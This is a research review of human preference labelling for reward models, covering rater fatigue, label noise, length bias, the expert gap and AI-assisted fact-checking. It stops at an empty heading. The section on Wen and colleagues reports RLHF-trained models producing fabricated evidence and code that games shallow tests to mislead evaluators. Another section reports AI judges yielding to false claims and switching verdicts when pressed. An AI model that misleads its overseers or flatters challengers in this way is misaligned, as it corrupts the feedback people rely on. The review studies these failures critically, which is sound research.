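Random order spreads the effects of fatigue and drift across items, though it doesn't prevent either. Answers from two models should be mixed throughout a project, so that raters don't judge one model while fresh and the other while tired. How common a category is can also change how readily people apply it. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, labelled uses of a phrase in research papers as annoying or legitimate. For this reason, they kept some older papers, where annoying uses were rare, in their second batch.

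Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having all raters finish a batch within about 48 hours, checking for long runs, and relabelling a small fixed set of items before each new batch, but they haven't tested these measures. Of the three, relabelling gives the clearest evidence of drift, and it works for questions of taste as well as fact.

The direction of the changes is often more informative than their number. Suppose raters change 20 of 100 yes-or-no labels on repeated items. If ten change in each direction, the changes are probably noise. If 17 change from "yes" to "no" and three from "no" to "yes", the raters' standard has almost certainly shifted. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. Detecting a fall in consistency from 80% to 70% is harder, and takes about 290 repeats at each of two points in the project. Few projects can ask one rater to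 do that many, so most would have to pool repeats from many raters.

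## What does a model learn from hurried or inattentive labels?

Scattered errors from raters who guess weaken the preferences a reward model learns. If raters instead have a habit of wrongly favoring one kind of answer, the model can learn that habit in place of those preferences, even when the number of errors is the same.

### Guessing and choosing the longer answer

Suppose careful raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, but 40% of labels come from raters too hurried to read the answers. If the hurried raters guess, they pick the better answer half the time, so it is chosen in only 68% of all labels (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5). Flipping 20% of the careful labels at random would have the same effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but the better answer still scores higher. Collecting more labels offsets much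 of the damage, although detecting a 68% preference takes nearly three times as many labels as detecting an 80% one.

Random errors shrink strong preferences the most. With the same 20% of labels flipped, a 99% preference appears as 79%, and its gap shrinks from 4.60 to 1.35. The gap for an 80% preference shrinks proportionally less, so the 99% preference's gap goes from more than three times as large to less than twice as large.

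The result is different if the hurried raters always choose the longer answer.

| What the hurried raters do | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 80% choose it (gap 1.39) | 80% choose it (gap 1.39) |
| Guess | 68% (gap 0.75) | 68% (gap 0.75) |
| Choose the longer answer | 88% (gap 1.99) | 48% (gap −0.08) |

If the better answer is longer in half the comparisons, label accuracy is 68% whether the hurried raters guess or go by length. But if they go by length, the reward model scores the worse answer slightly higher whenever it is longer. More labels of the same kind would only make this result more certain. The same would happen if hurried raters favoured answers that sound confident.

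In their work on rater strain, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how training can amplify a small bias. In idealised RLHF, adding Δr to the reward gap between two answers multiplies the odds of the model producing the favoured one by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the extra gap of 0.12 from their 53-to-47 example more than triples the odds.

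In real preference data, people tend to favour longer answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of people's labels from Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those from PRISM, and RLHF greatly amplifies slight preferences of this kind. Some of the preference for longer answers may be justified.

Reward models can also favor concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. One, built on Microsoft's small language model DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them picked it 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose. These figures don't show what caused either preference, so they aren't evidence about hurried raters.

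### Corrections for label errors

If developers know how often labels are flipped at random, they can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that does this by subtracting the expected contribution of flipped labels from the training penalty. The same idea applied to a single preference, with ε as the flip rate, is:

true preference = (observed preference − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

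For an observed preference of 68% and a flip rate of 20%, the formula gives (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6, which is the original 80%. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

Applying this correction to the raters who choose by length gives an impossible 113% when the better answer is longer, and 47% when it is shorter, which still favours the worse answer. Similar problems have appeared in experiments. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF either at random or according to answer length. When the flips depended on length and affected at least 20% of the labels, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method, which doesn't explicitly model the noise, performed better.

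In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), software corrected between 27% and 85% of flipped labels, depending on how clear-cut the original preferences were, and almost all the labels it changed had been flipped. But the paper concludes that flips on close calls "cannot be undone by any method". Hurried raters probably make many of their errors on close calls, so many of those may be impossible to correct. In some of the simulations, flips tied to an irrelevant feature did no more harm than random flips, so systematic errors aren't always worse than random ones.

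"Systematic" noise doesn't mean the same thing in every paper. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses the term for ratings of preference strength that shift one step up or down with equal probability. A method that handles this noise may still fail when every rater errs in the same direction.

### Fifty people and 200 swapped answers

Inattention can also affect what happens after a choice. In Wu's swapped-answer experiment, from *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 participants each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF and explained ten of their choices. For four of the ten, the page that asked for a reason showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The swap did not change their original choices.

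Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. These objections came from 11 of the 50 participants, and their written reasons fall into four groups.

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this wasn't the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Gave a reason that fitted their original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
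| Gave a reason too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

In one example from the third group, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which says that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu's headline figure, that 91% of swaps went undetected, covers several kinds of behaviour. Participants clearly defended the swapped answer in only 21% of the reasons they wrote. Those whose reasons fitted their original choice may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants noticed the swaps but kept quiet. The grouping of the reasons is also uncertain, because AI models did the first sorting and a later review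 reclassified 13 of them.

The experiment suggests that written reasons are a poor check on labels. Participants spent about as long explaining swapped answers as genuine ones, and wrote about as much, so a project that screened reasons by length or time would have missed the problem. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were careless, because nobody judged the same pair twice.

### Fifteen AI judges

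Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each judge chose one answer from each of 200 pairs and explained its choices. It then received a message that calmly referred to the other answer as the one it had picked. Nine judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

The judges had an easier task than the people did, because both answers and their own explanations were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only their choice, without an explanation, acceptance rose significantly for four of the fifteen. For DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges remained nearly perfect without their explanations, so the surge "from near-zero to over 50%" described in the paper's abstract does not apply to every judge.

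Most judges switched their choice when challenged. In another version, the message correctly stated which answer the judge had chosen, but claimed that the other was much better and asked it to reconsider. The median judge switched 91.4% of the time, based on thirteen judges, after excluding two affected by a coding error. A judge that switches this readily adds little information about which answer is better. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may switch less often, but replacing hurried raters with AI judges won't necessarily produce more stable labels.

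### Reward models trained on reversed labels

To measure the effect of bad labels directly, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing up to half of its 160,800 training labels. One set of models used DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and another used Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion. The table shows how the DeBERTa models did on 8,552 test pairs whose labels Wu did not change.

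| Training labels reversed | Drop in accuracy | Pairs on which the preferred answer changed | Correlation between score and answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | n/a | n/a | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 0.15 |

As more labels were wrong, accuracy hardly changed at first, but the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank quickly. The gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Wu treats this contrast as a warning about using accuracy as a measure. Much of the contrast is mathematical, because randomly flipping labels shrinks the gap between two scores but keeps their order, and accuracy depends only on the order.

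Errors in the test labels also hide some of the damage. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, a reward model that was right 90% of the time would score 70%, and one that was right 80% of the time would score 65%, so a ten-point fall would look like a five-point one. Accuracy on a dataset as noisy as HH-RLHF is therefore a weak warning sign, which is another reason to relabel a small test set carefully. Wu's statistical tests did detect the corruption, but they required a clean model for comparison or several training runs.

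The last column suggests that reward models rely more on length as labels get worse, but the trend is not steady. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29, then fell to 0.15. Wu describes it as growing from 0.16 to 0.39 with half the labels reversed, but the 0.39 comes from a different measure, which compares only the rank order of scores and lengths. That figure does show that a model trained on half-reversed labels, which are pure noise, still tended to rank longer answers higher.

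Wu also tested whether reward models trained on corrupted labels select worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selections. Its own selections beat a random choice by 0.335 points, while those of a model trained with half the labels reversed were no better than random. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as they had more answers to choose from, which Wu calls an "illusion of optimization". Such a rise is almost inevitable, because adding answers to a set can't lower its highest score. No people judged the answers, so the gains and losses are measured only by a reward model trained on the same imperfect data.

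Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many were wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels where the reward model scored the two answers closest together nearly destroyed what it learned, changing its preferred answer on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm, changing the preferred answer on 23%. Wu attributes the difference to close pairs having the most influence on training, although the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The experiment is also harsher than real haste, because a rater who guesses on close pairs is right about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every one of these labels.

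### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Randomly reversing labels can't show whether a model learns to exploit the shortcuts raters take. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) looked for this on two tasks with known solutions. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text from QuALITY and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it solved coding problems from APPS.

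For the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelance platform Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and compared each model's outputs before and after RLHF. The table shows how often raters accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise |
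|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading: votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming: the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

These rises are in percentage points, although the paper writes them with a percent sign. The 24.1-point rise is a relative increase of 59%. Each row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, probably about 100 of the 250, so the sampling error on each rise is roughly plus or minus 13 points. Nine of the ten programming raters made more errors after the model was trained, but with so few people this result is only borderline significant (p = 0.049).

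Raters made more mistakes after the models were trained, but not because they were trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on reading items before and after the training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs (558 seconds instead of 540). The trained reading models produced made-up evidence that was more convincing, and their answers contained fewer contradictions. The trained programming models wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the tests raters thought of. One faulty program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

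When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests the imperfect rewards were responsible, but doesn't link the problem to time limits. The judgments behind the first reward for the reading task had no time limit, and no one labelled the programs used in training. The three- and ten-minute limits applied only when raters tested the finished models, and Wen and colleagues didn't vary them. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether giving labelers more time during training would have produced a more honest model, or whether raters with more time would have caught the errors.

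### The dispute over the training setup

The reading results may also depend on flaws in the training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reading reward model received the text that the questions were about. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The language model received only the beginning of each text. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether these extracts contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient.

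A model trained this way has little chance to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The programming setup had milder problems. It cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, it had fallen from about 52% to 50% while the reward increased.

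In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but cut the texts again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original decline, although they claim at one point in their critique that it does. The new model or the new prompts must also have helped. The researchers didn't repeat the tests with human raters, so they didn't measure whether the corrected model's remaining errors were easier to spot.

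Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the rewards were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article, so a reward model that doesn't see the article is a reasonable stand-in for them. They added that common training software often cuts long texts, and that they had never instructed a model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. But withholding the text limits a rater more than hurrying them does. Parrish and colleagues' hurried judges, who could search the story, were still right 63% to 70% of the time.

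Raters did accept more of the wrong answers from the particular models that Wen and colleagues trained, and the critique doesn't change that. For the reading task, however, the experiment no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the size of the effect under better conditions is unknown. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

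The programming result is more directly relevant to hurried labels. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests because raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with raters' judgments almost as well as those judgments correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63), so it approximated a quick check fairly well. Training against it produced programs that passed quick checks without being more correct. Given the ten raters and the truncated problems, this result only tentatively suggests that a model can learn to satisfy shallow checking, even when the checkers can run the code.

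## Can more time, web search or running the code replace expertise?

Experts often judge difficult answers more accurately than ordinary raters do. This difference, called the expert gap, has three possible causes. The ordinary rater may not have spent enough time on the answer, may not have found the necessary facts, or may have found them but been unable to interpret them. More time helps with the first problem and web search with the second, but neither gives the rater the knowledge to interpret the facts.

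### Three causes of the expert gap

A physics question in *GPQA*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to running a science test on AI models, shows how the causes differ. Two quantum states have lifetimes of about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the task is to pick an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. The shorter a state's lifetime, the less precisely its energy is defined. Dividing a physical constant (6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds) by the shorter lifetime gives an uncertainty of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only 10⁻⁴ is large enough.

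Suppose a rater has to choose between two AI answers to this quantum physics question. A physicist in a hurry may misread an exponent, and another minute would help. A physicist who has forgotten the constant can look it up. Someone who has never studied quantum physics may not know that a state's lifetime affects its energy, and so wouldn't know what to search for or whether a formula on a web page applied.

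A simple model shows how the causes combine. Let L be the chance that a rater looks carefully enough, F the chance that they then have the facts, and J the chance that they can then judge them. If the rater guesses between the two answers whenever one of these steps fails, then:

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × L × F × J

The values below are hypothetical.

| Conditions | L | F | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
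| Short time budget, no search | 80% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| More time | 100% | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Search | 80% | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| More time and search | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| More time, search and expertise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Improving one step raises accuracy less when another step usually fails, because the chances of success multiply. If J were 10%, unlimited time and perfect search would bring accuracy to only 55%.

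Finding facts also takes some expertise. In *The Impact of Technical Domain Expertise on Search Behavior and Task Outcome* (2015), a study of 29 people, technical experts chose lower-ranked search results more often than other participants, although they too preferred the top ones. Two raters with the same search engine may therefore find different evidence.

### Half an hour with the web

The best-known test of what search can do for non-experts is GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023. They hired PhD holders and PhD students to write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two other experts in the same field then tried to answer each question, and so did three skilled people from other fields. These non-experts could use anything on the web except AI assistants. They spent over 35 minutes per question on average and could earn large bonuses for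 correct answers.

The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and the non-experts 34%. Guessing at random among the four options would give 25%. *All evaluations*, Artificial Analysis' catalogue of AI tests, gives these figures for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, but they are for the full collection.

If people either know an answer or guess, the non-experts' score of 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers, while the experts knew about 53%. With the same knowledge, non-experts choosing between one right and one wrong answer would be correct 56% of the time, and experts 77%. A majority vote of five independent non-experts would be correct 61% of the time and take almost three hours of work in total.

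In about a quarter of the cases where an expert's answer differed from the question writer's, the expert later described a clear mistake they had made. Counting these answers as correct raises the experts' score to 74%. The other 26% may include more expert errors, but some of the questions are probably flawed. Flawed questions would tend to make the gap between experts and non-experts look smaller, because expertise helps little when the answer key is wrong.

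Rein and colleagues paid question writers bonuses when experts got their questions right and non-experts got them wrong, which gave the writers a reason to avoid questions that a web search could settle. GPQA is therefore good evidence that some questions are too hard for intelligent, motivated non-experts even with a browser, but it doesn't show how common such questions are among the items that raters usually judge.

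GPQA Diamond adds a second selection step. A question qualified if most non-experts got it wrong and either both experts got it right, or one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Choosing questions by these answers exaggerates the gap between the experts and non-experts who gave them. Suppose three non-experts each have a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, and a researcher keeps only the questions that at most one of them gets right. Their accuracy on those questions will be about 20%, even if the questions are no harder than the rest. The 65% and 34% figures predate this filter.

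GPQA measured the gap that remained after generous time and unrestricted search, but it had no group without web access and no group with less time, so it doesn't show how much either contributed. Without the web, the non-experts might have scored 25%, or they might still have scored 34%. They were also highly educated, so ordinary crowdworkers might do worse.

AI models have since overtaken both groups. In a December 2025 run by the UK AI Security Institute, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% on GPQA Diamond, against an expert baseline of 69.7%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the test "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models now score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. If the expert's and the model's errors were independent, the model would be right in about 85% of the cases where only one of them was. An expert's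 unaided opinion is no longer a safe gold label for such questions, so a project needs a worked solution that people can check.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

MultiPref, the dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues used to study response times, is closer to ordinary feedback work than GPQA because people judge AI answers instead of answering questions themselves. It contains 10,461 comparisons among six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts with relevant graduate degrees labelled each comparison on a five-point scale.

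The four raters preferred different answers on about 39% of the pairs, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), not counting pairs on which everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. That count doesn't separate experts from crowdworkers, which *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) set out to do.

Jha's main analysis covers the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie. Jha describes 9.2% as a minimum because items on which each group agrees are probably easier than average. For the full dataset, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule used to settle splits within a group.

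The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of all comparisons, so two pairs of raters from the same group would also clash fairly often. The 23.6% therefore may not be an effect of expertise. The table compares Jha's results with two hypothetical cases in which all four raters are equally skilled and judge independently.

| | Two raters agree | Unanimous pairs give different labels | Unanimous pairs pick opposite winners |
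|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 49.9% (experts) | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Each rater picks the better answer 65% of the time, the worse 10%, a tie 25% | 49.5% | 25.5% | 3.4% |
| Each rater picks the better answer 68% of the time, the worse 17%, a tie 15% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 10.1% |

Neither case matches both observed rates, but chance alone can produce about this much disagreement. Repeating the analysis with each item's four raters split into random pairs would show how much of the difference depends on expertise.

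Jha also analysed human judgments from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, comparing the test's creators with experts they had recruited. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups' labels differed 30.5% of the time, and they chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. These two well-qualified groups disagreed about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

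The groups in MultiPref disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in overall quality as when they were close. Jha divided the items into thirds by the size of this gap. The groups' majority labels differed on 48.1% of items in the most closely matched third and 51.4% in the most widely separated third. (These rates are higher than 23.6% because they include items on which a group was split.) But the gap between two models doesn't measure how difficult a particular item is. A strong and a weak model may both answer an easy question well, and two similar models may give very different answers to a medical one. Dividing the items by how much specialist knowledge they require would test the expert gap more directly.

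MultiPref includes response times, but Jha doesn't compare how long the two groups took. The analysis by Kaufmann and colleagues can't show whether the experts were slower either, because it compared each rater's times only with that same rater's other times. If the experts were slower, some of the differences between the groups could come from effort rather than knowledge.

The experts' and crowdworkers' labels produced the same ranking of the six models. This was partly luck, because changing groups shifted the models' win rates by about two percentage points, and Jha estimates that this would change at least one position in a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. Opposite verdicts on single items affect a reward model even when they cancel out in a ranking, because it learns from individual labels.

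### When experts disagree

MultiPref assumes that raters within each group are interchangeable. Jha's 50.1% figure contradicts this. It also makes an expert's label a doubtful gold standard for those items, because another expert would have given a different label about half the time.

Experts can still disagree after long, careful evaluation. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, slide decks and technical drawings. The experts involved had 14 years of experience on average. The graders worked in the relevant occupation, saw the request and its reference files, and ranked the finished work without being told who or what had produced it. They took over an hour per comparison and agreed with each other 71% of the time.

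If every comparison had one right answer, ties never occurred and the experts' errors were independent, 71% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time. But Patwardhan and colleagues note that the graders also considered style, format and aesthetics. Two accountants may agree that both spreadsheets are correct and still prefer different layouts, without either making an error.

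Agreement was much higher in *MKA* (2026), another test of AI models on professional tasks, which broke the work into specific requirements. Three raters with knowledge of the field decided whether each piece of work passed or failed each criterion. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% expected by chance. The tasks were also different, so the increase from 71% can't all be attributed to the format. A plausible explanation for the format's effect is that experts can agree on whether a report includes a required calculation but disagree about how much a missing one matters. As with any rubric, agreement on whether work meets the criteria doesn't show that the criteria cover everything important.

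These results suggest using experts as the reference for the parts of an answer that their training lets them check, and asking them to show the calculation or source. A single expert's label is weak evidence about overall preferences. Comparing how often an ordinary rater and a second expert each agree with the first expert is a fairer way to measure the expert gap. If both agree equally often, the labels are not evidence that expertise matters on those items.

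The choice of reference labels also affects how accurate anything checked against them appears. Jha tested three AI judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The judges would therefore look more accurate to a developer who used the crowdworkers' labels as the gold standard than to one who used the experts' labels.

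### When raters can open the sources

Raters do better when they have the relevant evidence and can understand it. In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, judges did better when they had extracts from the story. But hired writers had picked those extracts, and a rater using web search would have to find the relevant passages alone.

Checking public claims is a more realistic case. For *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of judgments from crowdworkers on whether statements, including ones about politics and COVID-19, were true. The workers searched for sources as part of the task, and their judgments often matched those of professional fact-checkers. They also improved with experience. The results don't show how much of their accuracy came from searching, since some workers may have already known the answers or guessed correctly.

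The contrast with GPQA still makes sense, because web search could close most of the expert gap on a claim about a politician's vote but almost none of it on a GPQA science question. Votes are usually in a public record that most adults can read, so the main difficulty is finding it. A GPQA question may require someone to combine several ideas they have never studied.

Checking time also depends on how much evidence the checker has to read. *One note in three* (2026) examines errors in medical notes that AI software had written from recorded consultations. An independent clinician reviewed 16 suspected errors. Those the clinician could settle using the note and a supplied quotation took less than 90 seconds each. The slowest to check was a missing diagnosis, because confirming that something is absent means reading the whole transcript. Setting the same time limit for every suspected error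 would therefore allow more time than most of them need, but not enough to check the missing diagnosis.

The quick reviews weren't necessarily accurate. The clinician confirmed all 16 suspected errors, and a physician who worked on the study confirmed 29 of another 30. Nearly all the suspected errors may have been real, but reviewers who tend to agree with whatever they are shown would give similar results. Mixing in some false alarms would help tell these explanations apart. The same precaution applies to any page that shows a rater a quotation chosen to support one side.

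### When raters can run the code

Running a program can reveal a crash or a wrong result even to a rater who couldn't have found the bug by reading the code. But the rater still has to choose what to test and know what the correct result should be.

In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the students who judged the programs could test them but still accepted many wrong ones, including one that passed only 26.8% of the full test set. If a rater had drawn two tests at random from that set, the program would have had a 7% chance of passing both (0.268²). The rater's own tests must have been unusually easy for the program, which makes sense because the training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests. The rater would probably have caught the errors with a couple of harder tests, but not with more of the same kind.

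For rare bugs, the number of tests matters. A program that fails on 5% of inputs will pass two random tests 90% of the time but 50 random tests only 8% of the time. Software can run 50 tests in seconds if someone has already written them and worked out the right results. An experienced programmer can also save effort by testing likely trouble spots first, such as an empty list or a negative number.

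The experiment shows that being able to run code isn't enough to make raters reliable. All the students could run it, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done by reading alone. Giving raters good tests would let them use some of an expert's knowledge, even if they couldn't have written the tests themselves. If the tests fully cover correctness, they also provide the gold label, and raters can spend their time on qualities that tests don't measure, such as whether the code is easy to maintain.

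### Matching the help to the item

| Type of item | What is most likely to help |
|---|---|
| Recognising something familiar at a glance | Enough time to take it in |
| Finding a fact in a long text | Time to read, or a pointer to the right passage |
| Checking a public factual claim | Web search and time to use it |
| Checking whether code works | Well-chosen tests with known results |
| Advanced science or mathematics | An expert and a worked solution |
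| Overall quality of professional work | Several experts, with separate checks of specific requirements |
| Tone, humour and other matters of taste | Raters who resemble the intended users |

The clearest evidence that extra time improves accuracy comes from the simplest of these items, such as Lim and colleagues' photographs of dogs. In Parrish and colleagues' pilot, a little more time to skim barely helped judges answer questions about long stories, which they never had time to read in full.

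For public claims and code, extra time is useful mainly because searching and testing take time. A project that adds a search box but keeps a one-minute limit may see little benefit. For advanced science, GPQA's non-experts already had half an hour and web access, so paying ordinary raters for a few more minutes is unlikely to close the gap with experts. Identifying the advanced science items early and sending them to someone qualified would be cheaper.

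## Does help from an AI assistant bring raters closer to expert accuracy?

Experts are scarce and expensive, so developers have tried giving ordinary raters an AI assistant instead. Experiments can support three claims about this help: that raters do better with the AI than without it, that raters with the AI do better than the AI alone, and that they do as well as experts. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time, the AI 80% and experts 90%. If raters with the AI reach 72%, the assistant has helped them a lot, but the AI's labels would be more accurate without them.

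The main danger is over-reliance, where raters accept the AI's view when it is wrong and they would have done better unaided. Matters of taste have no wrong verdict, but raters who see an AI's preference first may report it instead of their own. The experiments below all use items with a checkable answer.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

The test closest to ordinary rating work comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters from Prolific, who could search the web, judged whether each sentence was accurate. The gold label was the majority view of three people specially trained in fact-checking.

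The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to do the same job. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, the AI's confidence was 61%.

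In the first wave, the AI was more accurate across the full set of sentences than the raters who were supposed to check it. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. A majority vote of about five raters was right on 80.6% of sentences according to the main text, or 84.7% according to the appendix.

### Sending raters only the unsure items

The AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, higher than either alone.

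The gain is small because raters could change few of the labels. Judging from its overall score, the AI was right on about 92.4% of the 1,638 sentences it kept. Even perfect raters on the other 280 would have brought the total to only 93.5%, because nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on a new set. However, people judge only 15% of the items, which saves a lot of labour.

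Routing also makes an assistant more likely to help. Jain and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to succeed where people alone were more accurate than the AI, as they were on these 280 sentences.

### What to show the rater

In the second wave, the researchers compared an unaided group with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's work. The table shows how three of these ten groups did on the unsure sentences. The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row.

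| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The paper's statistical analysis gives unaided accuracy as 67.3%, which fits the breakdown, although one caption gives it as 69.3%. The gain from evidence is therefore six percentage points, not the four implied by the caption.

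Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict made them much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Raters over-relied on the AI despite warnings on the page that it could be mistaken. Quoted evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A rater can more easily disagree with the AI after reading a genuine quotation than after reading a fluent argument for the AI's conclusion.

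The best display also depends on how accurate the assistant is. If raters kept behaving as they did in the table, seeing the AI's full output, including its reasoning and verdict, would make them more accurate than seeing only the evidence once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the items they saw. Above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than raters with either kind of help. Showing the full output would therefore be the best choice only when the AI's accuracy was between about 74% and 76%.

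Search results without selected quotations made little difference (68.7% accuracy). In another version, raters saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Their accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from the unaided group's. This version had twice as much text as any other, and the researchers suspect that raters may have ignored it.

The gain from evidence may be due to chance. It was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but evidence was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. If none of them had any effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one difference that large. When the researchers repeated the comparison and offered a bonus of an hour's pay to raters who were right at least 80% of the time, raters with evidence scored 72.4%, not significantly different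 from the 68.9% scored by unaided raters. The bonus also didn't reduce over-reliance on the full output.

The researchers then collected more labels from raters with evidence so they could use majority votes. Sending only the unsure items to these raters gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. But people from the earlier experiments could also take part in this round, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

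Another specialist would probably disagree with some of the gold labels too, so the remaining gap may be smaller than nine points. Routing and assistance together were more accurate than either unaided raters or the AI, but the experiments don't show how close they came to the accuracy of a single expert.

### The later wave

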